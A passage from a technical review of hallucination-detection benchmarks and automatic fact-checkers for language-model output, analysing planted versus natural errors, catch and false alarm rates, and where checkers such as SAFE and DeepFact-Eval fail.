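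Three language models wrote the falsified texts, and a text stayed in the set only if all three rated it highly. Qiu and colleagues then tested fourteen models on a smaller, balanced selection. Each model had to decide whether a text contained an error, mark the wrong words and correct them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 84.9% in English and 84.4% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 reached 71.3% and 63.1%. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

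The next table shows recall on falsified texts by degree, averaged over the fourteen models.

| Degree | Example of the change | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | A music duo from Tel Aviv, formed in 2010, moves to Reykjavik and 1985 | 87.5% |
| Moderate | An actress known for Hindi television becomes known for Marathi television | 76.7% |
| Subtle | A record's run of 29 weeks becomes 28 | 81.6% |

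The models missed more moderate errors than subtle ones, so difficulty did not rise steadily with subtlety. Moderate errors were also the hardest to locate, and the F1 score for marking the wrong words (SpanF1) fell to 39.5% on moderate texts. The correction rate, the share of correctly located errors that a model also repaired, was highest for subtle texts, at 81.7%.

Recall here counts an "uncertain" answer as half a catch, which makes cautious models look worse than they are. On English descriptions of invented things, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time and flagged the rest. It accepted none of the descriptions as true, but its recall was only 53.4%.

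The models also raised many false alarms. Average accuracy across models and languages was about 65%, while average recall over the three degrees was about 82%. If half the test texts were correct, as the balanced design implies, the models must have recognized about 48% of those as correct, roughly the same as a coin toss. A detector that flags correct texts this often will also flag some falsified ones without identifying the error.

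### Why the subtle errors were not the hardest

A HaluCheck text can contain several errors, and a model gets credit for the right verdict even if it notices only one. Qiu and colleagues changed 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and numbers in the Wikipedia passages. One passage, about a song, has five small changes and an invented citation. If a detector had a 30% chance of noticing each of six errors independently, it would notice at least one in 88% of such passages. Recall on whole passages therefore overstates how well a detector would catch a single small error, which is what an otherwise correct answer usually contains.

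This narrows the differences between degrees, but it can't explain why subtle errors were easier to detect than moderate ones, because Qiu and colleagues paired the number of changes with the degrees at random. A more likely cause is that, for some subtle texts, a model added false details to a passage it had already altered. In the song passage, it added that Variety magazine had confirmed the record's ranking in December 1946 and credited its "unique modulation". Such an addition gives the detector another false claim to find, and it may be easier to detect than a changed digit.

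The invented details probably also explain the high correction rate, because a model can repair one by deleting it but must supply the correct name to repair a swapped one. The rate also leaves out every error the model failed to locate, so it mostly covers facts the model had learned.

When a detector works from memory, its knowledge probably matters more than the size of the change. A model that has never heard of the duo from Tel Aviv has little reason to doubt that they come from Reykjavik, however large the error, while one that knows a date exactly can notice that it's off by a year. In Qiu and colleagues' Chinese tests, models that wrote more accurate descriptions were also better at locating planted errors, with a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen models.

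HaluCheck's degrees combine the size of an error with the number of errors and whether any material is invented, so its 81.6% is weak evidence that small errors are easy to detect. A better experiment would plant one error per passage and vary only its size.

### What search added

Qiu and colleagues also gave web search results to five versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. On average, the models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and they answered "uncertain" less often. Search generally helped more than letting the models reason at length. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, though some weaker models with search could still score below the best models without it. Qiu and colleagues report no setting in which search lowered the average scores, but they warn that search results can be incomplete, noisy or poorly matched to the text, and that weaker models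 struggle to use them.

The experiment does not show whether search helps with subtle errors, because Qiu and colleagues did not break down the gains by how subtle the errors were. It also does not show how much search would help a strong detector, because the five Qwen3 models had accuracies of only 52.8% to 63.1% on the Chinese texts without search, and the test did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro.

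The origin of the texts probably also made the search easier. For an altered Wikipedia passage, a search engine may return the original article with the correct sentence, and the model then only has to compare the two. A natural error usually has no correct original to find. For example, no page contains a corrected version of the SimpleQA sentence from HalluHard.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Farrow and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 to medical questions and had another model plant one error in each, chosen from 13 types. One type changes a numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. Another extends a finding about one group of patients to everyone. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

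They then applied a simplified version of SAFE to 380 answers whose planted error had left the rubric score unchanged. SAFE extracted the error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. About half of the errors it missed were lost when it split the answer into claims, before any search.

SAFE also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that these answers were free of errors, so some of the flags may have been right. The figure is also the share of answers with at least one flagged claim, so with 20 true claims per answer, a false alarm rate of 4% per claim would be enough to produce it.

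An error that is hard for one method to detect can be fairly easy for another. Search did best on invented evidence, wrong doses and added diagnoses. But wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well, because the writer of a rubric can't anticipate every number an answer might contain.

### Features that recur

Errors that replace a term with another of the same type were hard to detect in more than one study. HaluCheck uses such substitutions to define its moderate degree, which had the lowest recall and the lowest score for locating errors. In RAGTruth, swapped terms such as "disqualified" for "disparaging" are typical of the subtle conflicts, which detectors found less reliably than evident ones. The replacement fits the sentence about as well as the original, so the wording doesn't reveal the error.

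Small changes to numbers also recur among the errors reported as hard to detect, but the evidence is mixed. Farrow and colleagues' rubrics often missed changed doses and thresholds, while their search test was good at catching wrong doses. Niu and colleagues classify wrong numbers as evident errors. A changed number seems to be hard to detect mainly when the detector doesn't have the correct number to compare it with.

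Several test sets include errors in the relation between two correctly named things. HaluCheck assigns one person's attributes to another, and Huang and colleagues planted reversals of cause and effect. In one false MedHallu answer, aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels. A small Qwen model detected 68% of MedHallu's false mechanisms and 76.6% of its fabricated evidence. Web search could have trouble catching these errors because pages that mention both things are easy to find even when the claimed relation is false.

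There is less evidence that lost qualifiers make errors hard to detect. Huang and colleagues deliberately dropped qualifiers, and Farrow and colleagues' overgeneralizations are similar, as when a treatment for severe, treatment-resistant depression becomes a treatment for depression. The clearest sign that such errors are hard to detect comes only from MedHallu, where the same Qwen model caught 54% of incomplete answers, the lowest rate of any category. But incomplete answers differ from lost qualifiers because they can consist entirely of true statements, while a claim without its qualifier may be false. Farrow and colleagues left omissions out of their search test, and a checker that works claim by claim cannot look up a missing claim.

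Fabricated evidence was relatively easy to catch in MedHallu and in Farrow and colleagues' search test, although it makes up only 0.5% of MedHallu. Only HaluCheck found subtle errors easier to catch than moderate ones, and this may result from how its texts were made.

### Can planted errors stand in for natural ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that models may not make the errors that researchers plant. Niu and colleagues argue that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection benchmarks, likewise cautions that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, because the way the errors are created determines which kinds appear and how often. An ordinary answer is unlikely to have 60% of its names and numbers wrong, and nothing suggests that three-quarters of medical errors are misread questions.

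One reason to plant errors is that natural ones are hard to label. *OptArgus* (2026) reports that when AI systems write mathematical models for optimization problems, one output can contain several interacting errors, and experts struggle to tell closely related types apart consistently. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but on only 78.8% of the exact stretches of text. Of the stretches they marked, 13.5% may be true, because the annotators also marked plausible details that the source didn't mention.

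However, the labels in planted-error experiments have limits. About 98% of the changes were valid in the samples of altered texts that Qiu and colleagues inspected, but the labels cover only the planted errors. The rest of the text may contain natural errors, so Farrow and colleagues could not tell how many of SAFE's flags on the original answers were false alarms.

A compromise is to provoke natural errors. *Mycelium* calls this approach semi-natural and cites PsiloQA, which withheld the text a model needed and collected the false answers it then wrote. The errors are the model's own, but someone still has to find and label them.

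Direct tests of transfer from planted to genuine errors give mixed results. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews of scientific papers found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only about one flag in 14 was correct. Twenty errors are too few to establish a perfect catch rate, since a detector that catches 86% of errors would find all 20 about one time in 20.

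Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck and tested them on other collections. The models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agent records. Like HaluCheck's errors, those in the English text were artificial, so training a model to find one team's planted errors may not even help it find another team's.

HaluCheck transfers better as a test than as training material. Qiu and colleagues compared the fourteen models' scores on HaluCheck with their scores on 400 texts from collections of natural errors. Accuracy on the two correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, so models that did well on planted errors generally did well on natural ones too. The correlation for recall in English was lower, at 0.70. But a correlation would be just as high if every model caught 20 percentage points fewer natural errors than planted ones. Catch rates on planted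 errors are therefore better evidence of which detector is stronger than of how many natural errors a detector will catch.

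## Tests of automatic checkers on claims with known answers

Researchers can measure how many natural errors a complete checker catches if they have answers written by models, with a human label on every claim. They run the checker on these answers, including its web search, and compare its verdicts with the labels. Most papers report accuracy, or precision and recall on true claims, neither of which directly gives the share of errors caught. Several of the rates in this section are therefore converted from published scores.

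### The checkers of 2023

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), an early test set, contains 94 answers by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. The researchers deliberately looked for answers with mistakes. They took some from Twitter, where users had posted ChatGPT's errors, and got others by writing questions themselves. For the rest, they used questions from a public collection and kept only the answers that scored very badly on an automatic factuality measure. As a result, 61 of the 94 answers contained factual errors, some of them gross, such as the statement that "Trump was the second black president".

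The answers contained 661 claims worth checking. Ten annotators familiar with fact-checking worked in pairs and received five passages from an automatic search for each claim. These passages were enough to settle 439 claims. The annotators had to search by hand for the other 222, a third of the total, and 125 of these were true claims about specialized or local matters. A checker that used only the automatic results and flagged everything it couldn't confirm would have raised a false alarm on all 125.

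The checkers of the time did poorly. Wang and colleagues tested FacTool, FActScore, the search engine Perplexity.ai, and their own system with GPT-4 as the judge. Their own system did best, with an F1 score of 0.63 on false claims. Xie and colleagues later kept 159 false and 472 true claims from this set. With those counts, a program that flagged every claim would score about 0.40, and a checker that caught 63% of the false claims and flagged 12% of the true ones would score 0.63.

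Xie and colleagues ran their checker FIRE on those 631 claims with nine different models. The table shows five of them.

| Model in FIRE | Catch rate | False alarm rate | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 33% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 16% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 21% | 0.66 |
| o1-preview | 75% | 14% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 21% | 0.69 |

The best F1 score rose only from 0.63 to 0.69, even though Xie and colleagues had removed the claims without clear evidence. Checking the whole set cost $145.66 in model fees with o1-preview and $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini, but the two rates were nearly the same for both models.

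### Research reports with known errors

ChatGPT's 2023 answers are a poor guide to the errors of research agents, which read dozens of sources and write long technical reports. DeepFact-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in March 2026, tests checkers on such reports. PhD students proposed questions on topics they had published on, in five fields, including public health, education and control theory. Research agents from OpenAI and Google, and an open system built on a Qwen model, wrote reports answering them. The test set contains 621 sentences from 15 of these reports, and a checker can read the whole report for context.

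Huang and colleagues planted errors in 120 of these sentences. To make the errors realistic, they first studied failures in real reports and sorted them into 22 types by the stage of research at which they arise.

Collection errors are mistakes an agent makes in gathering evidence, such as inventing a source, crediting a finding to the wrong source, relying on a retracted paper or leaving out a study that disagrees. One planted error swapped the names of two papers in a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil. Guo et al. (2025) covers mobile pieces of DNA, and Forsberg et al. (2012) covers genes that stay put. Both papers exist and concern the topic, so a search for either confirms most of the sentence.

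Analysis errors arise when an agent misreads its evidence, for example by distorting a number, confusing two metrics or treating a correlation as a cause. One original sentence gave the frequency of resistance genes as about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. Huang and colleagues changed this to one in every 300 and wrote it as a percentage, which is harder to compare with the source.

Generalization errors overstate a correct finding. A study of 245 Duolingo learners found that persistence, motivation and age were among the factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered sentence, persistence was the primary factor and the other two had little influence.

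The agents' own errors are much like these. One report claimed that 75% of American participants in the 2024 PILLAR trial preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release that the report cited didn't mention it. Another report stated that positive emotions went with higher engagement among language students and negative ones with lower participation. The correlation it quoted, 0.798, was real, but the study had treated all emotions as a single quantity. A third called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling in uncertain conditions, a claim that recent surveys of the field neither establish nor refute.

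These errors are subtle by almost any definition, so DeepFact-Bench tests whether search catches subtle errors more directly than Factcheck-Bench does. But the comparison of checkers pools natural and planted errors, so it can't show whether the planted ones were easier to catch.

### From accuracy to catch rates

Huang and colleagues gave all the existing checkers the same model, GPT-4.1, so differences between them reflect how they search and judge. SAFE was 55.9% accurate, VeriScore 52.5% and FIRE 58.5%. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that they adapted for checking, reached 69.1%. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

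They also give precision and recall, but for supported claims, so precision P is the share of passed claims that are true, and recall R is the share of true claims that pass. When P is high, a claim that passes is probably true, but the checker can still raise many false alarms. The false alarm rate is 1 − R. Calculating the catch rate requires P, R and s, the share of all claims that are true.

A fraction sR of all claims are true and pass. These make up a share P of everything that passes, so the passed claims are sR/P of the total, and the false ones among them are sR/P − sR. Dividing by the share of false claims, 1 − s, gives the share of false claims that the checker passes:

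1 − r = sR(1/P − 1) / (1 − s)

A checker's accuracy, precision and recall together determine s, which is between 61% and 62% for nearly every checker in the comparison. With s = 61.3%, SAFE's recall of 40.6% and precision of 76.3% mean that it passed 20% of the false claims and flagged the other 80%. The other catch rates in the table come from the same calculation.

| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | False among passed claims |
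|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | 28% |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 61% | 49% | 32% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | 24% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | 33% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 77% | 12% | 14% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The catch rates are approximate because they depend on the share of claims that are true. Huang and colleagues' counts of planted and natural errors imply a share of about 59%, slightly lower than their published scores imply. Using 59% would make SAFE's catch rate 82% and GPT-Researcher's 29%, but the overall pattern would be the same. The table omits one other agent, SmolAgents, because its published accuracy, precision and recall cannot all be right for this set of claims.

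Passing every claim without reading it would give an accuracy of about 61%, higher than that of any of the four older checkers. GPT-Researcher's accuracy was much higher than SAFE's, even though GPT-Researcher missed nearly four out of five errors. Of the claims it passed, 33% were false, compared with 39% before the check, so its approval was weak evidence that a claim was true. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-Researcher mistakenly accepted sources that matched the topic without confirming the detail. Giving it a larger search budget raised the cost per claim from $0.18 to $0.28 and slightly lowered its accuracy.

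### Catching errors without recognizing them

SAFE caught 80% of the errors, the same share as DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 and close to the 78% of planted medical errors that SAFE caught. But it also flagged 59% of the true claims, so its catch rate alone doesn't show that an ordinary search can identify most subtle errors. SAFE flagged about 67% of all the claims in the test set. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 67% of the errors, only 13 percentage points fewer than SAFE caught.

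The likely reason is that the evidence for a technical sentence is often spread over a long document, so a few snippets seldom contain it. Without that evidence, SAFE tends to label the claim "not supported", which counts as catching an error whenever the claim is false.

A whole sentence fails if any one of its atomic claims fails, and this rule increases the effect. Suppose a sentence has four atomic claims and SAFE wrongly flags each true one 20% of the time, independently of the others. It would then flag 59% of true sentences, which is the rate in the table. In a sentence with one false claim and three true ones, it would have a 49% chance of flagging at least one of the true claims. To catch 80% of such sentences, it would need to flag the false claim only 61% of the time, and some of those flags would also come from missing evidence.

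These numbers are illustrative, since the average number of atomic claims per sentence could be different. Checkers can be compared by subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate, because random flagging always gives a difference of zero. The difference is about 21 points for both SAFE and GPT-Researcher, so they are about equally bad at telling true claims from false ones, although one flags too readily and the other hardly ever. DeepFact-Eval's difference is 65 points with GPT-4.1 and 72 with GPT-5.

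SAFE's flags would be nearly useless to someone revising this kind of material. If 5% of the claims in a similar report were false and the checkers' rates stayed the same, about one in 15 of SAFE's flags would be correct, compared with about one in three for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5.

### How DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report so that it can identify what a phrase like "the study" refers to. It then writes up to five search queries meant to cover the subject broadly. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads and summarizes each document the searches return.

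Summaries tend to lose the details on which a subtle error depends, so DeepFact-Eval then returns to each document with follow-up questions about what the claim needs and the summary left out. For the altered sentence about Duolingo learners, a useful question would be how much motivation and age mattered. If the answers are not enough, it can run a second round of searches before it gives a verdict with reasons. It can keep up to 40 sources in total.

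This procedure seems to matter more than the strength of the model. DeepFact-Eval with Qwen3-32B, an open model, caught 66% of the errors and flagged 23% of the true claims, by the same conversion. That 43-point difference is twice what any of the older checkers or GPT-Researcher achieved with GPT-4.1.

However, checking one sentence with GPT-4.1 takes more than half a million input tokens and costs $1.16, so a report with 200 claims would cost over $230. To reduce the cost, Huang and colleagues also tested a version that checks related claims in groups and shares the evidence among them. This version costs $0.30 per claim in groups of five and $0.21 in groups of ten.

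They describe the loss of quality as minor, since accuracy falls only from 83.4% to 77.9% in groups of five and 76.3% in groups of ten. The loss looks more serious in the catch rate, which falls from 77% to 62% and 56% respectively, while the false alarm rate stays at 11–12%. Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from missed errors, so grouping is a poor way to save money if the purpose of the check is to find them.

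Even the full version of DeepFact-Eval misses some errors. One sentence described three collections of questions, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining several facts. DeepFact-Eval found the paper the sentence was about, confirmed that the paper used all three collections, and passed the sentence. But most questions in Natural Questions can be answered with a single fact. As in the SimpleQA sentence, only one descriptive phrase was wrong.

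In another case, a sentence mentioned research that proposed special models for scoring long texts. DeepFact-Eval found a paper that attributed this to an earlier work, and accepted the sentence. The earlier work had actually used existing language models as judges. The checker read its source correctly, but the source was wrong, and the checker would have had to read the earlier work to find the error.

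### Whether DeepFact-Eval had an advantage

DeepFact-Eval's lead may be overstated because its own output influenced the test labels. Experts set the labels in several rounds. In the last two, they reviewed DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons, produced first with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5, and changed a label whenever they found the reasons persuasive. None of the older checkers had the same opportunity to influence the labels. Huang and colleagues recognize the general risk that repeated revision could tune a test set to the checkers involved.

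The planted errors offer some protection against biased labels, because Huang and colleagues knew those answers from the start. They report that no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval on these claims. The lead is also too large to be an accident of which reports they chose. When they repeatedly resampled the 15 reports, the advantage over GPT-Researcher had a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 percentage points, though resampling can't correct for biased labels.

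A fairer test uses labels that DeepFact-Eval had no part in producing. On 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, it agreed with the original labels 82% of the time. FIRE's rates on the full set of 631 claims work out to an accuracy of 81% with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with o1-preview. A program that accepted every claim would score 75%. Reading whole documents therefore brought no visible advantage over reading snippets on these short claims from ChatGPT's answers. Some of the labels are doubtful, which may hide a real difference, but snippets may also be enough to settle most of these claims.

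FIRE did much worse on research reports than on ChatGPT's answers. Its catch rate fell from 66–85% on Factcheck-Bench, depending on the model, to 59% on DeepFact-Bench, where its false alarm rate was 42%. Part of the drop comes from scoring whole sentences instead of single claims, and from including claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The rest is presumably due to the harder material, so high scores on general knowledge don't carry over to specialized text.

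### Newer checkers on general questions

Most newer checkers still work on general answers. Zheng and colleagues tested their checker, EAVer, on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labeled claims from long answers by language models. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to run the entire check. It groups related claims, judges them from memory when its confidence is high, and searches the web to check the rest, making about three searches per answer.

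Judging by their False Support Rates, EAVer caught 64% of the false claims, FIRE 52%, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 34%. Qwen3-8B caught only 10% before the training and without search.

SAFE's catch rate was 34% in this test and 80% on DeepFact-Bench, although it used GPT-4.1 in both. Zheng and colleagues do not give false alarm rates, but their other scores allow a rough estimate. If about 80% of the claims are true, SAFE flagged about 12% of the true claims, and EAVer and FIRE about 13% each. SAFE's catch rate would then be 22 points above its false alarm rate, almost the same difference as on DeepFact-Bench. SAFE apparently distinguishes true claims from false ones about equally badly in both tests, and the kind of text determines which mistake it tends to make. It passes too many claims on familiar subjects, where search results are full of pages that seem to agree with the claim, and flags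 too many on specialized subjects, where the results contain little of use.

GPT-4.1 without search caught 39% of the false claims on FaStFact-Bench. SAFE caught fewer, though it used the same model and ran over a hundred searches per answer. GPT-4.1 alone also had the better combined score for true and false claims, 70.7 against 62.1. An older search procedure can evidently fail to make use of the information in its model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, caught 58% of the false claims without search.

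A weakness of these comparisons is that the systems were not all judged on the same claims. Each system splits the answers into claims itself, and Zheng and colleagues score only the claims that resemble one in the answer key. FIRE's claims matched the key particularly poorly. If a system drops an error while splitting an answer, that error may not count against it.

*ElementCheck* (2026) avoids some of this by scoring whole sentences from the same collection of answers. It introduces a checker that finds the pairs of entities a sentence connects, such as a person and an invention. The checker judges simple sentences directly and complicated ones pair by pair. If a connection is still unclear, it writes a new claim about that connection and searches again.

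With GPT-4o-mini, this checker caught 56% of the false sentences and flagged 13% of the true ones. A single search per sentence, without the second look, had caught 16%. But the checker gave no verdict on about 13% of the sentences in the test. If it skipped false sentences as often as true ones, it caught about 48% of all false sentences.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.1 raised the catch rate to 80%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 33%. The difference between the two rates grew only from 43 to 47 points, so most of the apparent gain came from flagging more claims, both true and false. In DeepFact-Eval, by contrast, changing from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 improved both rates. A stronger model is not always a better checker, and whether its greater strictness helps may depend on the evidence it receives.

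The highest accuracy comes from a small test. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a checker that sends two queries per claim to several search engines at once. On 50 answers from the older FacTool dataset, the checker with GPT-4 judged 91.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 84.1% for FacTool with GPT-4 in 2023.

FactSearch's published scores are consistent with it flagging 36 of 48 false claims and 8 of 176 true ones, a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 5%. FacTool's scores are consistent with it flagging 45 of 56 false claims and 26 of 177 true ones, a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15%. FactSearch's higher accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms. It caught a slightly smaller share of the errors, though with so few false claims the difference could easily be chance. With GPT-5.2 its accuracy was 92.7%, but the published scores for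 that version are not consistent enough with each other to calculate a catch rate.

Fang and Mackenzie also describe a subtle error that FactSearch caught. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. This is true of only some diseases, and FactSearch flagged the claim as too general after finding mixed results in academic papers and on health authorities' websites. However, many public pages discuss that comparison, so a search can find much more evidence about it than about a single study of Duolingo learners.

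## Experiments that locate where a check fails

A catch rate doesn't show which part of a checker needs repair. The checker can lose an error when it splits up the answer, fail to find the passage that would settle the question, misread a passage it has found, or trust a page that is wrong. More searching would help with only some of these failures. Several research teams have therefore tested one step at a time, usually by giving the checker everything it needs for the other steps.

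### True claims that add up to a false text

Checkers that verify atomic claims one at a time assume that a text is true if all its claims are. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that this assumption can fail when a model combines facts about different people with the same name. They gave Llama 2 some Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. One article or the other supports each claim, so the biography gets a perfect FActScore, the share of a text's atomic claims that Wikipedia supports.

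To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. Annotators scored 300 biographies by three models in two ways. Under FActScore, a claim passes if the article on anyone with that name supports it. Under the stricter D-FActScore, the annotators group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. They then find the person who best fits each group and accept only the claims that person's article supports.

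| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap found by annotators | Gap found automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 7.3 points |

About one in six of Llama's claims was true, but of a different person from the one the biography seemed to describe. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It copied sentences from the passages well, but Tulu was better at telling the people apart.

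Grouping claims by person could also repair the check, and the last column shows the results when language models did the grouping and checking. They recovered most of the gap for Tulu, about half of it for Llama and less than half for ChatGPT. Wikipedia makes the task easier because each person has a separate article. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages concern the same person, for example by matching a doctoral student's LinkedIn profile to a list of publications. Chiang and Lee leave that to future work.

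True claims can also mislead without any confusion of names. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the only error is the word "because", which is lost when a splitter turns the sentence into two separate facts.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured the effect of a related error, a false order of events. Its test set, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into events, a program changed their order, and the model then retold them as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy before the breakup and her evening out with John. The altered version contains only real events, but it puts the evening with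 John first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

The detectors had the original book text or transcript, so this test did not involve web search. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a correct summary above an altered one, so guessing scores 50%. FActScore, which splits a summary into short claims and checks each one, scored 50.5% with GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source, so splitting the text removed almost all of its ability to detect the change. AlignScore, which checks sentence by sentence, scored 56.6%.

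Zheng, Lapata and Pan graded the alterations by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Given whole summaries, GPT-4o mini scored 68.8% when 80–90% of the pairs were reversed and 58.6% when 5–15% were. Unlike in HaluCheck, the smallest changes were the hardest to detect.

They also tested a repair, DoveScore, which still splits the text but checks the order of events as well. The score is

α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D

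where S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the same share for descriptive claims, S_O falls from 1 toward 0 as more pairs of events are out of order, and α is the share of claims that describe events. DoveScore reached 65.3%, almost 15 points more than FActScore but only one point more than GPT-4o mini reading the summaries whole. On the subtlest alterations it scored 57.9%, slightly less than the plain reading. The repair therefore recovers what splitting had lost and adds little else.

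MontageLie contains deliberate deceptions, and nothing suggests that models often reorder events this way by accident. Ordinary answers are more likely to contain false causal links. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences, which preserves a causal link stated within one sentence but not a sequence of events that runs through a paragraph.

### When the judge has the evidence

When a checker returns "not enough information", this suggests that the search failed. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by following the evidence for 293 claims through every step of a checker. They took 100 claims from FEVER (short claims based on Wikipedia), 93 from FEVER 2.0 (claims written to fool checkers) and 100 from AVeriTeC (real-world claims with evidence from the web). The judge was a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, which read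 at most eight passages per claim.

One half of the experiment made the search almost trivial. The collections for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 held only 46 and 52 passages, all of which annotators had marked as evidence for some claim. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. Of the 293 claims, 228 had annotated evidence, and for 226 of those a single search gave the judge all of it.

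The checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, even though the judge had the complete evidence for 56 of them. The most common error, with 34 cases, was labeling a claim "not enough information" when the annotators had labeled it supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those cases.

One of the claims was that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a Wikipedia sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The checker's program then looked for a passage that supported the claim, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

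The program applies four such validation rules after the judge answers. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge has marked the same way with enough confidence. A "supported" verdict also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim. If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". For claims with a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who made the statement and when. The program changes any verdict that fails a rule to "not enough information".

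In 18 of the 33 cases, the judge gave a definite verdict and a rule overturned it. In the other 15, the judge itself abstained. Across all 293 claims, the rules overturned 24 verdicts. Ten of these had been correct, five went from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong before and after.

The rule about reporting words caused seven of the ten lost verdicts. The program looks for words in a list, and it treated the noun "states" as a verb in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)". On AVeriTeC, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. A program that labeled every AVeriTeC claim refuted would have scored 66%.

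The judge's own abstentions seem to come from a stricter standard of proof. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. For four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence traced the story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. In other cases it did not take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. These explanations are tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no independent annotators validated them. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts comes directly from the saved replies, so it does not depend on these categories.

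When a checker reports both "refuted" and "not enough information" as "unsupported", a verdict of "not enough information" on a false claim still counts as a catch. The same verdict on a true claim becomes a false alarm, even though the judge had the proof.

To test whether the problem was specific to one small model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical passages for the same claims. All ten returned "not enough information" for some claims that had a definite label, from 17 out of 215 for the 9-billion-parameter model to 82 for the worst judge. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters did so for 28. The mismatch between reasoning and verdict also occurred in eight of the ten judges, 27 times in total. But nobody checked whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

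A program could repair the mismatch by ignoring the verdict field and deriving the verdict from how the judge marked the passages. This would have produced the right label in all five cases of this kind among the 33, and in 19 of the 27 across the ten judges. Pavlíček and colleagues calculated this from saved replies and did not run a checker that works this way. They also did not run a checker without the rules. The 71% on AVeriTeC is the accuracy of the verdicts before the rules changed them. A more careful trigger for the rule about reporting words remains untested.

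### When the checker has to find the evidence

The other half of the experiment used the same claims, model and limits, but the evidence was somewhere in a full collection of documents. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0 this was a complete copy of Wikipedia, cut into 20.8 million passages. For AVeriTeC it was 72,768 archived web documents, divided among the 100 claims.

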